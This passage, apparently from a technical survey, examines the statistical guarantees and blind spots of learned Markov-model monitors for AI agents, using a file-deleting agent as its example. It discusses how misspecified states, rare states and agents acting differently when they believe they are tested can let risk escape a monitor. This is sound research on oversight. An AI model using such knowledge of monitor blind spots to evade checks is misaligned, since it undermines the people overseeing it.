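The errors have such a large effect because the agent stays in the same state for hundreds of steps, and the same small bias applies at each step. *Conditioning* measures this. From some states, the system might or might not still reach a given target. Each of these states has a probability that, within ℓ steps, the system enters a state from which it either cannot reach the target or is certain to. The conditioning is the smallest of these probabilities, and ℓ is the smallest number of steps for which all of them are above zero.

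Over ℓ steps, wrong transition probabilities add an error of at most ℓ × η. After that, the matter is still open with a probability of at most 1 − c, where c is the conditioning, and only those runs can pick up further error. The total is therefore at most

ℓη × (1 + (1 − c) + (1 − c)² + …) = ℓη / c.

While the agent is waiting, the outcome is decided in one step with probability 0.002, so c = 0.002 and ℓ = 1. The bound on the error is 0.001/0.002 = 0.5, and the actual error was 0.25. Bazille and colleagues use this comparison to show that their bound is within a factor of two of the actual error even in a badly conditioned system.

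Write B for the largest value of ℓ/c over all possible targets. The theorem for CTL requires the number of visits to each state i to be at least

nᵢ ≥ (1.1 × B)² × H,

where H is the number from Chen's stopping rule, taken for whichever transition out of the state demands the most. (If several states have more than one possible next state, δ is divided by the number of such states.) For the waiting agent, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the calculation runs as follows:

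- B = 1/0.002 = 500.
- (1.1 × 500)² = 550² = 302,500.
- The most demanding transition is the one from waiting to waiting, with a learned probability of 0.998. For this, H = 738 × [0.25 − (0.498 − 0.067)²] ≈ 47.
- 302,500 × 47 ≈ 14 million visits to the waiting state.

Someone who only wants to know how likely the agent is to delete the folder could estimate that directly from 185 runs. At an average of 500 steps per run, that is 92,500 steps, about 1/150 of the 14 million.

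The 14 million is more than the theorem's argument requires. The formula computes H for an error of 0.1 and scales it up by 550². If the testers apply the stopping rule directly at the necessary precision of 0.1/550, they need about 470,000 visits, because the rule reduces the number of visits needed for extreme probabilities much more when ε is small. That is still five times the data needed for the direct estimate.

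Most monitors avoid the worst of this because they predict only a fixed number of steps ahead, h. Over h steps, errors can add up to at most h × η, however bad the conditioning is. The waiting agent has about a 1% probability of deleting the folder within ten steps, and the faulty chain gives 0.5%. The estimate is still half the true value, but it is off by half a percentage point instead of 25. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) makes the more general point that small errors in the transition probabilities have small effects over a fixed number of steps, but can have large ones when the property has no time limit.

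Well-conditioned systems need far fewer visits. From "sorting", the file-tidying agent has a 0.8 probability of making a backup, which settles in one step whether it will lose data. From "deleting without backup", the next step always settles it. B is therefore only 1.25, and the theorem requires about 230 visits to "deleting without backup", which takes about 1,150 runs. These runs give a guarantee that covers the risk at every state, because the proof bounds the error from the worst possible starting point.

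The factor 1.1 in the formula allows for the error that smoothing adds. Smoothing is needed because the argument about conditioning fails if a possible transition has probability zero in the learned chain. Bazille and colleagues therefore smooth every transition they know to be possible, and choose the smoothing constant so that this adds at most a tenth to the statistical error. For the 20 recorded deletions without a backup and ε = 0.1, the constant is 0.056. With two possible next states, this raises the estimated risk from 10% to 10.2%, whereas a constant of 1 would raise it to 13.6%.

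### What the experiments found

Bazille and colleagues tested their method on five small systems built for the purpose, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The table gives the average number of steps the learner had to observe.

| System | States | Transitions | Steps for one time-to-failure property | Steps for all CTL properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three-state system | 3 | 4 | 191 | 1,463 |
| Second three-state system | 3 | 7 | 991 | 4,159 |
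| 30 states, all equally likely to come next | 30 | 900 | 2,753 | 8,404 |
| Nine components that fail and get repaired | 64 | 204 | 1,386 | 1,872,863 |
| 200 states, all equally likely to come next | 200 | 40,000 | 18,335 | 79,823 |

In four of the five systems, covering all CTL properties took between three and eight times as many steps as covering one. In the fifth, which has nine components, it took 1,350 times as many. All nine components almost never fail together, and the learner can learn that this is very unlikely without observing it even once. But CTL also includes properties about what happens after all nine fail, so covering every property requires observing that state often enough.

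The number of steps in the last row looks too small for the guarantee. With 79,823 steps, the learner visits each of the 200 states about 400 times, so each possible next state follows about twice on average. By chance, some follow four or five times and others never. If we group the next states that followed too often, the learned chain overestimates the probability of entering that group by roughly 27 percentage points, while the guarantee allows at most 10. This happens because the proof bounds the largest error in any single transition probability, but the theorem needs a bound on the sum of the errors out of a state. When a state has only two or three possible next states, other bounds in the proof are loose enough to roughly make up for this. With hundreds of possible next states, the guarantee is believable for a property fixed before recording, but not for all properties at once.

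The bounds were conservative for a single property. The researchers repeated the time-to-failure experiment 1,000 times on each of the two three-state systems. The learned failure probability was within 0.1 of the true probability 999 times for the first system and 995 times for the second, compared with the 950 guaranteed.

They also applied the single-property method to much larger systems, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. One was Herman's algorithm, the token-passing ring on which Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee's learner ran out of memory with 11 computers. With 17 computers, it has 129 million states, and 506 runs averaging 27 steps were enough. A contract-signing protocol with more than a quadrillion states took 38,000 runs. It needed more because the probability being estimated was ½, the worst case for the bound, not because it had more states. Covering all CTL properties of either system would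 be infeasible, since the learner would have to visit every state many times.

### Learning from one long run

All of these figures assume that testers can return the system to its starting state and record an independent run each time. But an assistant that works for the same office for months produces one long run, a chain in which each step depends on the last. For this setting, researchers have worked out the *minimax* error, which is the smallest error that any method can guarantee for the worst possible chain.

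*On Learning Markov Chains* distinguishes two tasks. In the first, a model has to predict the next state. Its expected error falls towards zero at a rate close to 1/n after n steps, whatever the chain. States that the system rarely visits add little to this error, because the model rarely has to predict from them. In the second task, the model has to get the transition probabilities right in every state. Without further assumptions, the worst-case error does not fall however long the run is, because the chain may have a state that the run never visits.

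The worst-case error falls with more data if the rarest state takes up a known share π\* of all steps in the long term and no transition probability is too close to zero. After n recorded steps, the expected squared distance between the learned and true probabilities out of a state is then about 1/(n × π\*), and no method can do much better. The product n × π\* is the expected number of visits to the rarest state. If an agent spends one step in 10,000 in its rarest state, a recording of a million steps includes about 100 visits to it, and the typical error there is about 0.1. A model of an AI agent can therefore predict the next action very well overall and still estimate risk poorly in the rare state that a monitor is meant to catch.

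Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, proved upper and lower bounds on the necessary run length that match except for logarithmic factors. The length depends on the share of time the chain spends in its rarest state and on the *spectral gap*, which measures how quickly the influence of the starting state fades. An agent that works in one way for weeks and then switches to another has a small gap. A million steps from one of those phases contain much less information than a million steps spread over many phases.

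Testers don't know the spectral gap of the system they are recording, and earlier bounds of this kind relied on an assumed value. Karagulyan and Alquier (2026) explain why this is risky in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*. If testers assume the gap is at least 0.1 and it is really 0.05, their guarantee is void, and if it is really 0.9, the guarantee holds but is needlessly weak. Karagulyan and Alquier instead estimate a version of the gap from the recording and include the estimate's uncertainty in the bound. In simulations, their bound was almost as tight as one computed from the true value.

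Their bound covers a predictor's average error, not the probability of reaching a bad state, so it does not replace the results on conditioning. It also applies mainly to chains with finitely many states, and the estimate of the gap gets worse when some states are very rare. *Minimax estimation of the pseudo-spectral gap of continuous Markov chains* (2026) studies the same estimation problem for continuous chains.

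### Systems with choices

An agent's behavior also depends on what its users ask for. A Markov decision process can represent these requests as actions, and the natural quantity to estimate is then the highest probability of a violation under any choice of actions. Counting violations in ordinary runs doesn't give this probability, because ordinary users may not choose the worst requests.

In the usual method, a learner records runs, computes an interval for each transition probability, and then computes the lowest and highest values of the maximum risk that are compatible with all the intervals. If these two values are more than ε apart, it records more runs and recomputes them. Early methods with a PAC guarantee were useless in practice. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, point out that one of them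 would have to run for longer than the age of the universe before its first update, even on a chain with 12 states. Their algorithm often gives reasonably precise results within minutes. The main improvement is that it counts individual transitions, so every recorded step helps refine the model, whereas the older algorithm kept only running averages.

In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found an error in the "and tries again" step of most published methods, including that of Perez and colleagues. A 95% interval is right 95% of the time if the testers fix the number of runs in advance. If they compute a new interval after every batch and stop when they like the result, they get many chances to be wrong. Kueffner and colleagues prove that for the common kinds of interval, when δ is small and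 the testers never stop checking, the interval is certain to exclude the true value eventually.

A company testing an AI agent can easily make the mistake of running tests until the upper end of the confidence interval falls below its safety threshold, then publishing that interval. Even if every calculation is correct, the interval doesn't show that the agent meets the threshold at the stated confidence.

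The simplest remedy is to divide δ among the checks, using δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds δ. Ashok and colleagues do this, although a bug in their original program undid it. Each successive check needs more runs for the same precision. With δ = 0.05, the tenth check uses an error probability of about 0.00005 and needs almost three times as many runs as a single planned check would.

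Kueffner and colleagues use *confidence sequences*, intervals that are all correct at the same time with probability 1 − δ, however long the testers continue. One way to build them is to imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar for each candidate value q of the probability and bets against q, using the frequency observed so far to predict each new outcome. If q is the true value, the bets are fair, and the probability that the gambler's money ever exceeds 1/δ dollars is at most δ. The sequence therefore excludes any q for which the gambler's money has ever exceeded 1/δ dollars, or 20 dollars for δ = 0.05. Because this bound covers the entire history of bets, testers can look at the interval after every run and stop whenever they want.

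In tests on standard models, a corrected version of Ashok and colleagues' algorithm needed on average 50 times as many samples as the best method for each model. Kueffner and colleagues' best method, which applies the betting idea directly to the risk instead of to each transition, needed 1.3 times as many. Part of the gain comes from better intervals. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) had already improved the intervals for recordings of fixed size, reducing the number of samples by up to a factor of 100.

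These algorithms choose their own actions during recording, which a company can't do if it has only logs of its users' requests. *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains* (2022) derives sample sizes for this case and finds a trade-off between the number of samples and how quickly the past stops affecting the logged process. The logs contain no data on requests that users never made, and no formula can supply it.

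### What testers have to know beforehand

The time-to-failure theorem requires little knowledge of the chain beyond its list of states. Every run must eventually either fail or return to the start, and testers can record until one of these happens. Guarantees for properties without a time limit usually require more knowledge of the chain, because an unrecorded transition may be impossible or merely rare. If the 4,000 recorded steps of the waiting agent had included no deletions, plain counting would have put the probability of ever deleting the folder at zero, when the true value is 0.5.

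One solution is to know which transitions are possible, even without knowing how likely they are. Bazille and colleagues assume this knowledge for their CTL theorem, and consider the assumption reasonable for people who designed the system themselves. It is partly reasonable for AI agents. If the software around a language model has no command for deleting files, the engineer can rule out every transition into "deleting". But if the agent can run arbitrary programs, the engineer can rule out very few transitions.

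The other solution is to know a lower limit on the probability of every possible transition. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, about 3,000 visits to a state without seeing a given transition are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the transition is impossible. Ashok and colleagues call this a light assumption for many systems, such as chemical reactions with known rates. It is hard to justify for a language model, which assigns at least a tiny probability to almost every possible continuation of a text. Kueffner and colleagues note that without either kind of knowledge, a PAC guarantee for reaching a state at any time in the future is impossible in general. Failures too rare to appear in the recordings require separate methods.

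Knowing the lower limit may also help less than hoped. Perez and colleagues give a worst-case formula for how long a run must be to show a system's long-term behavior, based on the number of states and the smallest transition probability. For 10 states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and a 10% chance of error, the formula gives about 600 billion steps. Most real systems settle down far sooner, but a tester who knows only the number of states and the smallest probability can't prove that a given system does.

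Nearly all of these results assume that the states are already known and that the next state depends only on the present one. Much less has been proved for learners that also have to find the states, as the merging algorithms do. *Learning Deterministic Probabilistic Automata from a Model Checking Perspective* proves for one such algorithm that the estimated probability of an LTL property converges to the true one as the amount of data grows. This is consistent with the impossibility result for LTL, because convergence for each formula separately does not limit how much data another formula may need. It also does not bound the error for a given amount of data, so a tester with 1,000 traces cannot use it to calculate how far off the model may be.

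## What if the learned model leaves out something that matters?

A learned chain is misspecified if its states leave out something that affects what happens next. With more traces, it gets closer to the *best-fitting chain*, the most accurate chain that can be built from those states, which averages over whatever the states leave out. A PAC bound limits the distance between these two chains, but not the distance from the best-fitting chain to the real system.

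### Two behaviors averaged into one

Suppose that the file-tidying agent gets a "disk almost full" error early in some runs, and that it skips the backup only after this error. Of 100 recorded runs, 25 contain the error, and the agent skips the backup in 20 of those. In the other 75, it always makes one. As before, a deletion without a backup loses data one time in ten. The abstraction drops the error message, so all 100 runs pass through the same state, "sorting". The risks in that state are:

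- after the error: 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%
- without the error: 0 × 0.1 = 0
- in the learned chain: 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%

The 2% is the average of the two true risks, weighted by how often each situation occurred (0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 0). No run has a 2% risk. With a 5% threshold, the monitor should go off during sorting in every run with the error, but it doesn't go off until the agent is already deleting files. With 18,445 runs, the Okamoto bound guarantees that the estimate is within one percentage point of the share of runs that lose data, but the estimate is still six points too low for an agent that has had the error.

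In general, write z for the omitted information. With unlimited data, frequency estimation gives

p̂(i, j) → Σ P(z | i) × P(j | i, z),

where the sum runs over all values of z, and P(z | i) is the share of visits to state i in which z applied. These shares come from the recordings. If the error later occurred in 75% of runs instead of 25%, the average risk would rise to 6%, although the agent would respond to each situation exactly as before.

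A chain can get even the average wrong when the safety property depends on several steps. Suppose each run covers two folders, the error affects both, and the property is "the agent never deletes twice in a row without a backup". The chain gives a violation probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, because it assumes the two skipped backups are independent. They have a common cause, so the true probability is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 16%.

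Cho and colleagues prove a PAC bound for the transition probabilities in their models of language-model agents. For a state with 24 possible next labels, the bound requires about 49,000 visits to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimated probability of any group of next labels is within 10 percentage points of the true value. The true value describes the agent's average behavior in that state, so even 49,000 visits guarantee nothing about how the agent behaves there after an error.

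### Why language-model agents strain the Markov assumption

A system with a long memory can still satisfy the Markov assumption if its state includes the memory. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a loop in which the software builds a prompt from the current state, the language model returns a completion, and the software computes the next state from the current state and the completion. This makes the agent Markov by construction with respect to its full state.

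But the full state includes the user's request, every earlier message and tool result still in the context, and any notes the agent has saved. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a context length of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500,000 possible contexts. The same context will almost never appear twice in the recordings, so the learner has to group contexts under coarse labels, and a chain over coarse labels need not be Markov.

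An agent's memory can also persist from one run to the next. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes memory used within a task from memory carried across tasks. An agent that saves a note on Monday may behave differently on Tuesday because of it. Its runs are then not independent, so the sample sizes in the previous section no longer apply.

Cho and colleagues measured how much history reduces uncertainty about the next label in real traces, using bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. For SWE-agent, an agent that repairs software, the uncertainty was 2.16 bits with no history, 1.06 bits given the previous label and 0.80 bits given the previous two. If the labels formed a Markov chain, adding the earlier of those two labels would have made no difference. For SWE-smith, another collection of coding traces, adding it made less difference, reducing the uncertainty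 from 0.63 to 0.55 bits. These figures leave out any effect of the text in the messages, which the abstraction had already removed.

### Building the agent to fit a finite model

Engineers can also restrict the agent until a finite model fits it. In *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) divide an agent into a control program, which engineers write, and a language model, which picks among the actions the program permits. They argue that the kind of model that fits an agent depends on what the agent can store between steps. Their example is an agent that books a flight to London for under $500.

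In the most restricted design, the agent has a fixed set of slots, such as destination, date, budget and confirmation, and each slot has a limited number of possible values, so the control program has finitely many states. A Markov chain can then represent the agent, or a Markov decision process can if the probabilities of some tool results are unknown. Standard software can compute, for instance, the probability that the agent books a flight without the user's confirmation. The agent can ask for missing details and make the booking, but it can't gather an unlimited amount of information or nest tasks to unlimited depth.

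Adding a *stack*, a memory in which only the newest entry is accessible, lets the model represent nested tasks. For example, if the user asks the agent to check the calendar before booking, the agent sets the booking aside, checks the calendar and then resumes the booking. Software can still analyze the risk, using a more complicated kind of model.

An agent that can write any number of notes and reread them in any order can research flights indefinitely. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that agents made of transformers (the type of network behind most language models), a memory and simple tools can carry out any computation a computer can, so no general method can determine whether such an agent will ever reach a dangerous state. The same is true of several restricted agents that share an unlimited store, such as a common folder.

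This theoretical limit matters less for a monitor, which predicts only a fixed number of steps ahead. Operators can also cap an agent's steps and storage. The number of possible runs is then finite, though usually far too large to learn from recordings.

The argument for the restricted design has a gap concerning probabilities. Koohestani and colleagues let an abstraction merge two situations if the control program permits the same actions in both, even if the language model chooses those actions at different rates. The file-tidying agent is allowed to back up or delete from "sorting", with or without the error, so the abstraction can merge the two situations and the chain will still give 2%. To close the gap, engineers would have to build every prompt from only the control state and the newest input, discarding the rest of the conversation. The researchers acknowledge that the context window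 acts as a memory, and that the learned model may be unsound if it omits a variable that influences the agent's actions.

This restriction limits which tasks the agent can do well. An agent that forgets the conversation at every step can fill in a booking form but would be poor at repairing software. The model also needs a lot of data, even though it is finite. With 50 destinations, 365 dates, ten price bands and a yes-or-no confirmation, the booking agent has 365,000 combinations of slot values. To learn anything from a few thousand runs, engineers would have to merge most of these combinations, and they could again merge situations that carry different risks.

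### Finding better states in the recordings

People usually choose states by hand. Wang and colleagues' monitor for a household agent relied on handwritten conditions such as "stove on". Cho and colleagues rebuilt that monitor for five collections of agent traces that had no such conditions, and used the labels themselves as states. They scored how well it separated failed runs from successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even with the best of 20 settings for each collection, the scores were only 0.53 to 0.72. The experiment doesn't measure how much handwritten conditions would have helped, because there were none for these traces.

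Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement is an established way to find states automatically. A program starts with a coarse model, searches it for a path to a violation, and checks whether the real system could follow that path. If it couldn't, the path exists only because the model treats different situations as one state, and the program splits that state. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) extended the method to systems with probabilities. The extended method checks paths against a description of the original system, and nobody has such a description for an AI agent.

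*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings in place of the description. A developer chooses which variables to record at each tool call, such as the number of files written or whether the tests passed. TriCEGAR then builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these variables, choosing at each branch the question that removes the most uncertainty about the agent's next action. Each endpoint of the tree becomes a state.

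In "sorting", the uncertainty about whether the file-tidying agent will make a backup is 0.72 bits. The question "has there been an error?" leaves no uncertainty in the 75% of runs without an error and 0.72 bits in the other 25%, an average of 0.18 bits across all runs. The reduction is large, so the tree would probably include the question and create separate states with risks of 8% and zero, but only if the developer had chosen to record error messages.

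The next action is also not always the right thing to predict. In an earlier example, the agent lost data in half of its deletions from shared folders and in none of its other deletions. If the agent does the same thing after both kinds of deletion, knowing whether the folder is shared doesn't help predict the next action, so the tree puts both kinds in one state. The researchers mention that the tree could instead predict whether a run ends in a violation, but this requires recordings with enough violations.

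Some evidence suggests that using outcomes helps. Cho and colleagues grouped labels partly by how the runs containing them turned out. This raised the score for predicting the outcome from 0.55 to 0.70 on ATBench, a collection of traces labeled safe or unsafe, but made no difference on SWE-agent.

After building the tree, TriCEGAR is meant to look for counterexamples. If the model contains a path to a violation that no recorded trace follows, it splits the state where the path departs from the recordings. Suppose the model has a state for the error but only one "sorting" state. The model then contains a path on which the agent has no error, skips the backup and loses data. No trace follows this path, so TriCEGAR would split "sorting", which is correct here. But a path may be missing from the recordings because it is rare. Splitting the state would then remove a real danger from the model,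 since TriCEGAR gives unrecorded transitions a probability of zero.

Koohestani and colleagues left this refinement step for future work, so their test covers only the decision tree. They generated 1,000 ordinary traces of randomized file reads and writes, and 1,000 with deliberate anomalies, such as extreme lengths, unbalanced reads and writes, or malformed file paths. TriCEGAR flags runs that are unusually improbable under the learned model. It detected the anomalies in length and read-to-write ratio, but it also raised many false alarms about the ratio. The researchers blame states that merge too much, which the refinement step should fix. Randomized file operations are also much easier to model than an agent whose actions depend on a long conversation.

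### When learning is hard even with the right form

Even if a hidden Markov model describes the agent exactly, that model may be impossible to learn. Two different models can produce the same distribution of observations, and then no amount of data can show which one is correct. Zubia and Jansen (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, prove that an algorithm can always decide whether a given model shares its distribution with another. For some families of models, deciding this is at least as hard as problems with no known fast method.

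For a monitor, the ambiguity matters only if the safety property concerns a hidden state. Models with the same distribution of observations give the same probability to any event that the trace records, such as "data lost" appearing in the log. If data loss is never logged, the models may give different risks for it, and the recordings can't be used to choose between them.

In other cases the data is sufficient, but the computation takes too long. Suppose the file-tidying agent encounters 100 yes-or-no facts in each run, such as whether a file is older than a year, and each is true half the time, independently of the others. In 95% of runs, the agent skips the backup if an odd number of the facts in some secret subset are true and makes the backup otherwise, and in the other 5% it does the opposite. A hidden Markov model with about 200 states can represent this behavior, because it only has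 to track the position in the run and whether the number of true facts in the subset so far is odd or even.

A few hundred traces contain enough information to identify the subset, since any wrong subset matches the agent's behavior only about half the time. But there are 2^100 (about 10^30) subsets to search. If the secret subset contains at least two facts, no single fact is correlated with skipped backups, and a nearly correct subset matches the behavior no better than any other wrong one.

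Computer scientists call this problem *learning parity with noise* and widely assume it has no fast solution, although nobody has proved this. *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024) uses a version of the assumption in which the required computation grows almost exponentially with the number of facts. *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models* explains that, under the noisy parity assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn every hidden Markov model, and that the same construction applies to probabilistic automata. Finding the right states can be hard even without randomness. Zubia and Jansen cite Gold's 1978 proof that finding the smallest deterministic automaton consistent with labeled examples is NP-complete. A fast method for it would therefore also solve thousands of other problems that appear to be hard.

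These are worst-case results, and few agents are likely to base their actions on the parity of a hundred facts. *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models* also gives an efficient algorithm with a PAC guarantee for *nonsingular* models, where, roughly speaking, no hidden state behaves like a mixture of the others, but it notes that many practical models don't meet this condition. *Learning Geometrically-Constrained Hidden Markov Models for Robot Navigation* (2011) describes the remaining choice between learning from a restricted class of models and fitting a general hidden Markov model, which may work well but has no PAC guarantee. Prevent does the second, using the Baum-Welch algorithm.

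Testers of AI agents can often write the history themselves, which gives them another option. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023) studies learners that choose a history and then sample what follows. It shows that parity with noise satisfies the conditions of one of its learning theorems. In the example, testers could rerun the agent with one fact changed. If that fact belongs to the secret subset, the probability of skipping the backup switches between 5% and 95%. About a hundred such comparisons, each repeated a few times, would reveal the whole subset.

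### Tests that can reveal a wrong model

The most direct test is to group the recorded visits to a state by what happened earlier, then compare what happened next. The file-tidying agent skipped the backup in 20 of the 25 runs with the error and in none of the other 75, a difference far too large to be chance. The losses are much weaker evidence. Two occurred in the 25 runs with the error, where the chain predicts an average of 0.5, and two or more would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Testers who have recorded few failures should therefore start by comparing actions.

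Even if nobody recorded the error message, repeated behavior can still reveal that the model is missing something. In the runs with two folders, the agent skips the second folder's backup 20% of the time overall, but 80% of the time when it skipped the first. The chain predicts 20% in both cases.

Tests that look back only a few steps can be falsely reassuring. For SWE-agent, adding a third label of history reduced Cho and colleagues' estimate of the uncertainty only from 0.80 to 0.79 bits, as if two labels were enough. But a neural network that used up to 50 earlier labels reached 0.51 bits. (It used a different split of the data, so the comparison is rough.)

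Counting longer histories directly soon becomes impractical, because 24 labels can form 13,824 histories of three steps. On Mind2Web, a collection of 500 web-browsing traces, the estimated uncertainty rose from 0.74 to 0.79 bits when the researchers added a second label. Extra information can't increase the true uncertainty, so this rise must be an estimation error.

Cho and colleagues conclude that an agent's behavior depends mostly on the action just before. This describes the average step reasonably well, but common steps dominate the average, and a safety monitor has to be right about rare ones. However, adding history does not always help. When the researchers used two labels of context instead of one to predict which runs would fail, the average score fell by 0.021. More detailed states are each visited less often, so reducing misspecification can increase sampling error.

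Testers can also learn a model from some of the traces and check how well it fits the rest, but the choice of measure matters. Cho and colleagues use *replay fitness*, the share of a new trace that the model can follow before it reaches a transition it doesn't contain. Their models scored at least 0.997 on held-out traces from every collection. But a trace gets a perfect score if each pair of neighboring labels occurred somewhere in the training data, so testers can't use the score to detect dependence on earlier events. Models learned from one language model's traces also scored 0.96 to 0.99 on traces from other language models doing the same tasks, although the transition probabilities differed. Replay fitness was no better than guessing at predicting which runs would fail.

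A stricter test compares the predicted risk with the share of held-out runs that end in a violation. The file-tidying chain passes this test too if the testers pool all the runs, because it predicts 2% and about 2% of the runs lose data. It fails if they check the runs with the error separately. Of 1,000 held-out runs, about 250 would contain the error, and around 20 of those would lose data, while the chain predicts 5.

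A model that passes such a comparison has no large error for the groups the testers compared, under the conditions in which they recorded the traces. The test can't rule out that the agent's behavior depends on something missing from the logs, such as whether the agent believes it is being tested.

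## Can a monitor allow for its own uncertainty?

The monitor for the file-tidying agent reports a 2% risk during sorting whether that figure comes from 100 runs or 100,000. With a 5% threshold, it raises no alarm in either case, even though two losses in 100 runs are consistent with a true risk of 7%. An engineer can account for this uncertainty in the model by giving each transition probability a range and having the monitor report the highest risk the ranges allow. Alternatively, the engineer can measure any predictor's error on past runs and add a safety margin of that size to its predictions.

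### The highest risk the recordings allow

Skurka and colleagues compare monitors with an *ideal monitor*, whose reported risk is as close as possible, on average, to the system's actual risk, given only what a monitor can observe. If engineers know the true hidden Markov model, a monitor that tracks the full distribution over its states is ideal. After a warning in the file-tidying agent's log, this monitor reports a risk of 7%, although the actual risk then is either 10% or zero. A *cautious monitor* reports at least as much risk as the ideal monitor on every trace, but this can still be less than the actual risk.

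An *interval hidden Markov model* gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit. It represents every hidden Markov model whose probabilities lie within those limits, and the monitor reports the highest risk that any of them assigns to the trace. If the true model is among them, the reported risk cannot be lower than the true risk.

For the file-tidying agent, 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals can serve as the ranges. The probability of skipping the backup (20 of 100 runs) then lies between 13% and 29%, and the probability of losing data afterwards (2 of 20) between 1% and 32%. The highest risk during sorting is

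0.29 × 0.32 ≈ 9%.

With a 5% threshold, the monitor now goes off at the start of every run, which would mean 98 false alarms on the 100 recorded runs. This accurately reflects how little evidence the recordings provide, but operators would soon ignore such a monitor. More data would help. With 400 runs at the same rates, the upper limits fall to 24% and 19%, the highest risk is 4.6%, and the monitor does not go off until the agent starts deleting without a backup.

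The claim that the risk is at most 9% holds with at least 95% confidence. It depends only on the upper limits of the two ranges, and each limit is too low with a probability of at most 2.5%. The guaranteed confidence that both ranges contain their true values is only 90%, because each range can miss with a probability of up to 5%.

Larger models need wider ranges. If a model has 100 uncertain transitions, each range needs 99.95% confidence for all of them to hold together with 95% confidence. At that level, the upper limit for losing data after a deletion rises from 32% to 49%. Taking the worst value of every range at once also makes the result too pessimistic, because the recordings are unlikely to be misleading about everything in the same direction. Even with only two ranges, this method gives 9%, compared with 7% from counting losses directly.

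### Finding the worst case quickly

Infinitely many models fit the ranges, so the monitor can't try them all. Skurka and colleagues instead turn the search into a Markov decision process, in which each action is a choice of probabilities within the ranges.

The program first computes the highest risk within the prediction horizon for each state. It then makes one copy of the model for each observation in the trace and connects the last copy to two end states, "violation" and "safe", using those risks as the transition probabilities. Only runs that match the observed trace should count, so the program sends every other run back to the start.

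In the log example, the 86% of runs without a warning go back to the start until a warning appears, and the probability that there is no backup is then 71%, as before. At the upper limits of the two ranges, that probability rises to 80%. The highest risk is therefore 0.80 × 0.32, or about 26%, compared with 7% from the point estimates.

The size of the decision process is roughly the number of states times the length of the trace, and standard methods solve such problems in polynomial time. Because each copy of the model has its own ranges, the same transition can take different probabilities at different steps. This can only raise the reported risk. On a model with 2,161 states, Skurka and colleagues' program took 20 milliseconds per risk estimate, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for a monitor that uses point estimates.

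### How the ranges shrink

Skurka and colleagues don't use confidence intervals as their ranges. They start every transition with a very wide range, such as 1% to 99%, and narrow it as data arrives. Suppose that the system has left a state N times and taken a given transition k of those times. The program updates each limit of the range to

new limit = (n × old limit + k) / (n + N),

where the *strength* n says how many observations the old range counts for. Each range has a low and a high strength. The program normally uses the high one, but switches to the low one when new frequencies fall outside the range. That moves the contradicted limit further toward the new data and leaves the range wider. After each update, it adds N to both strengths.

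The width of the range depends heavily on the initial strength. For the 20 deletions with two losses, a strength of 10 gives a range of 7% to 40%, while a strength of 1 gives 10% to 14%. The recordings give no reason to prefer either strength. Skurka and colleagues choose low strengths so that the data takes effect quickly.

They prove that the ranges converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples grows without limit, so the monitor converges to the ideal one. The theorem assumes that the learner has the right states, and it does not give a confidence level for any finite number of samples. The method also relies on engineers to say which transitions are possible, for instance from the laws of physics.

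With this update rule, the monitor can become less reliably cautious as data accumulates, because doubling the data roughly halves the width of a range but reduces the sampling error only by a factor of about 1.4. Suppose the true rate of loss is 10% and the strength is 10. After 20 deletions, the upper limit is at least 33%, even if none of them caused a loss. After 2,000 deletions, processed in one batch, the upper limit falls below the true rate about 26% of the time. The shortfall is usually less than a percentage point, so it matters little for most thresholds, but the monitor is no longer guaranteed to be cautious. An engineer who needs a stated confidence level could use the same monitoring program with Clopper-Pearson ranges.

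Ordinary sampling narrows the ranges of common states quickly and leaves those of rare states wide. Skurka and colleagues therefore direct the sampling with a refinement loop:

1. The program samples new traces and computes the lowest and highest risk for each.
2. If the average gap between the two is below a chosen limit, learning stops.
3. Otherwise, it takes the traces with large gaps and picks states the system could have been in at various points along them.
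4. It restarts the system from those states, records what happens, updates the ranges and returns to the first step.

This requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state. The recordings must also include the true states, which are hidden from the monitor only while it is operating. An aircraft simulator can provide both, but nobody can read off the true state of a language-model agent.

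### Results on robots and aircraft

Skurka and colleagues tested the method on six simulated systems whose true models they knew, so they could compute the ideal monitor. The airport models are versions of the runway example. In the evasion models, one robot observes another's position and estimates the risk of a collision. The last system is the board game snakes and ladders, where the "violation" is reaching the final square.

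| System | States | Transitions | Steps observed | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes and ladders | 101 | 502 | 15 | 5 |
| Evasion, smaller | 1,001 | 3,878 | 10 | 20 |
| Airport, small | 1,170 | 5,557 | 15 | 25 |
| Evasion, larger | 2,161 | 8,667 | 12 | 20 |
| Airport, large | 10,760 | 56,577 | 125 | 35 |
| Airport, large with more detailed sensor noise | 21,520 | 152,170 | 125 | 35 |

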